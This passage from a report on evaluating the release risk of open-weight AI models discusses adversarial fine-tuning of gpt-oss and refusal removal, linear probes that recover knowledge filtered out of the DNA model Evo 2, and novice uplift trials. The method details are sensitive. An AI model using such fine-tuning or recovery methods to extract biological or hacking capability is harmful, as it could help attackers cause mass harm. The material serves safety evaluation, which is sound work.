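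The gpt-oss study suggests that web browsing matters more for biology than for hacking. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of their biology model's improvement to removing refusals and adding a browser. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The difference makes sense if biology questions mostly require facts the model lacks, while hacking challenges mostly require persistence and careful tool use.

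The developer should run the hazardous task under three conditions:

- with no outside information
- with the most relevant documents already in the prompt
- with a search tool and no documents

The second condition shows whether the model can use the facts, and the third shows whether it can find them. A small model might pass under the third condition only because it searches badly. Poor search would give little protection against a user who can find papers but needs help understanding them.

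When testing the model with search, the developer should block websites that contain the answers to the test questions, as Wallace and colleagues did, because a model that finds the answers there has not solved the problem. The developer should still leave ordinary scientific papers available, because a real user would have them.

To see how much the model adds, the developer should also test novices who have the same documents or search engine but no model.

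If a filtered model exceeds the limit when given documents, the developer needs a smaller model or a closed release, as with the 7B assistant. In a closed release, the developer could leave out the search tool and screen what users paste in. If even a small model exceeds the limit with documents, neither filtering nor a smaller model makes an open release acceptable.

### What it can do after determined fine-tuning

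The last test is to find out what a capable attacker could turn the model into. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues described how OpenAI had tried to find this out for gpt-oss before releasing it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, data on the hazardous subject and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch.

They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b on biology problems with a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges of the kind used in competitions. For comparison they used OpenAI's closed o3 model and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology results were:

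| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten practical knowledge | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols | Worse | Slightly better than R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than R1 with browsing |

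The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had created training data specifically for that skill. Asking several copies the same question and taking the most common answer did not help either.

Fine-tuning for hacking achieved less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time poorly and giving up too early, and the extra training did little to correct them. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker searching copied code on a private computer might be able to make that many attempts, but hundreds of attempts on a live system would probably attract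 attention.

The fine-tuned model was mostly weaker than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level in both subjects. Other open-weight models scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that the release added little risk, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them all the same tools, so they probably underestimated what those models could do and made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss, because they trained it on fairly small datasets and did not give it the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They acknowledge that giving it those documents might have increased its capabilities further. This is the most important attack to try for a developer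 relying on a filter, and *Deep Ignorance* and Maiwald and colleagues both tried it.

Newer models have also overtaken all those in the comparison. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the open-weight models tested alongside Beam included Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The study's method is still useful, but its results are little help in judging how a new release would compare with the models available now.

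If a filtered model exceeds the limit after fine-tuning, the developer should fall back on a smaller model or a closed release. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the developer should not treat the final score as the worst case. The developer should also test fine-tuning and documents together, since an attacker can use both.

### Knowledge that ordinary tests miss

Biology models need an additional check because they can hold useful information that does not appear in their normal predictions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of tests called BioRiskEval and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2, an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2's developers had excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes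 animals and plants.

Their first experiment tested whether an attacker would need data on the exact virus of interest. They fine-tuned Evo 2 on all but one of a group of related viruses, then measured the model's perplexity on the one left out. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower perplexity means better predictions.

Recovery depended on how closely the viruses were related. When the researchers held back a single species, perplexity fell within 50 training steps to the level of harmless sequences from the original training data. This took 0.72 hours on an H100 chip, or about $3 at the $4 hourly rate used earlier. When they held back a whole genus, the next larger group, perplexity in one virus family fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps but stayed above the harmless level. In the other family, it had not fallen significantly after 2,000 steps.

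Removing one dangerous species from the training data would offer little protection if its close relatives remain. A developer should run tests that hold back individual species and tests that hold back larger groups of related species, to see how far a model can generalise from the data an attacker is likely to have.

The second experiment measured how well the model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses. The average correlation between its predictions and laboratory results rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 2,000 steps, which took 28.9 chip-hours, or about $116. This brought it close to ESM-2, a protein model trained without such a filter.

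But the researchers could get a similar result without fine-tuning Evo 2. They fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity, to laboratory measurements for a small share of the mutations. The probe's predictions for the remaining mutations had a correlation of 0.159 with the measurements. A developer who looked only at the model's ordinary predictions would have seen a correlation near 0.034 and concluded that the filter had worked.

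Some of the probe's success came from the measurements used to fit it. The same method reached about 0.10 with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model not trained on DNA sequences. That figure is calculated from Evo 2's published 52.8% improvement over Llama. Evo 2's advantage over Llama is therefore better evidence of what Evo 2 had learned than its full score of 0.159. The advantage was larger in a test of how severe influenza strains are in mice, where Evo 2 reached a correlation of 0.46 and Llama about 0.26, but that test covered only 369 records, all for influenza A.

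Wei, Che and colleagues also had no unfiltered version of Evo 2, so they could not show whether fine-tuning had restored everything the filter removed. ESM-2 is not a direct substitute, because it has a different design and was trained on proteins instead of DNA. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training an unfiltered model of each size. A developer should do the same, at least on a small scale.

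Wei, Siegel and Henderson say in their summary of the work, *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, that correlations of around 0.2 are far too low for reliable misuse. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the filter was weak than that Evo 2 is dangerous. If a probe finds much more hazardous knowledge than the ordinary test does, the developer should widen the filter to related sequences or keep the weights private. The developer should also run the probe on a smaller candidate before assuming that it contains less of this knowledge.

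### Comparing the model with those already public

A developer may find that its model exceeds the limit but is no more dangerous than models that anyone can already download. Reflection used this kind of comparison when it rated Beam's biological risk "Limited", meaning that the model would not materially help attackers or expand the threat relative to comparable open-weight models.

Reflection published the weights on October 16, 2026 (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*), and the technical report followed in November. Reflection had applied general filters to the training data and left filters for specific harms for later, although it says it also excluded operational hacking material such as malware.

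The biology rating drew on the knowledge tests, tasks in which models worked as agents, refusal tests and a trial with 20 people who had no scientific education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Experts scored the plans, which nobody tried in a laboratory. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, but one person accounted for about 85% of the Kimi group's total.

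The trial is too small to support Reflection's firm conclusion that neither model materially helps novices. If one of ten users scores above zero, the true share of novices who would do so could be anywhere from almost none to about 45%. Every participant also had a model, so the trial could not show how much either model added to ordinary internet research. The knowledge tests ran without tools, so they do not show how much better Beam would do with documents. Refusals also offer little lasting protection once the weights are public.

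*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) used a different baseline, comparing people who had a model with people who had only public tools such as a search engine. For the biology tasks, participants needed at least one college-level course in a relevant subject but could not have finished a degree in it. Such people may be more likely than complete beginners to turn a model's advice into a workable plan, so a trial with them is less likely to end with almost everyone scoring zero. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confirmed a material benefit from the model only for radiological weapons.

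#### The case for and against this baseline

The argument for comparing a model with those already public is that withholding it does not keep people from getting the same capability elsewhere. If Beam were unavailable, for example, an attacker could download Kimi K3 instead. Withholding Beam would therefore deprive legitimate users of a useful model while barely hindering attackers. Marshall notes that Beam came out a day after Meta released the weights of an even larger model, so withholding Beam might have made little difference to what was available.

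The main objection is that small steps add up. Suppose each developer accepts a model whose hazard is at most *d* above that of the most dangerous public model. After *n* releases, the hazard could be as high as

*H*(start) + *n* × *d*

If the hazard starts at 2% and each release adds one percentage point, it reaches 12% after ten releases, exceeding the 10% limit even though every developer has followed the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly argues that decisions about openness should rest on demonstrated safety and the risks in context rather than precedent.

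Models with equal test scores can also differ in how easily people can misuse them. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a similar decision about the company's Inkling models. After fine-tuning them to comply with harmful requests, the company found them comparable to existing open-weight models. But it calls such a finding "important but not sufficient", and also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful capabilities more accessible. Cost could matter too. Reflection promotes Beam as needing fewer tokens per task, which would also make it cheaper to misuse.

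Comparing a new model with public ones weakens the reason to use either intervention. If public models already contain the virology knowledge, a developer can argue that filtering its own model would protect nobody. If every developer reasons this way, no strong open-weight model will lack that knowledge. Filtering is most valuable when the new model reasons better than the public ones, because that model could do more with the same facts. A sensible rule would keep the absolute limit and add the comparison as a second requirement.

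### Retesting and staged release

After any change to the size, filter or later training, the developer should repeat all four tests, and it should hold back some questions until it tests the final candidate. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe models and a developer tries five unsafe candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 23%, assuming the errors are independent.

When the results are close to the limit, the developer can release the model in stages. Thinking Machines suggests starting with a small group of users, widening to monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. The developer can also let people fine-tune the model on its own servers, where it can watch what they do and withdraw access. This could reveal attacks that its testers missed, although a careful attacker might wait until the weights are published.
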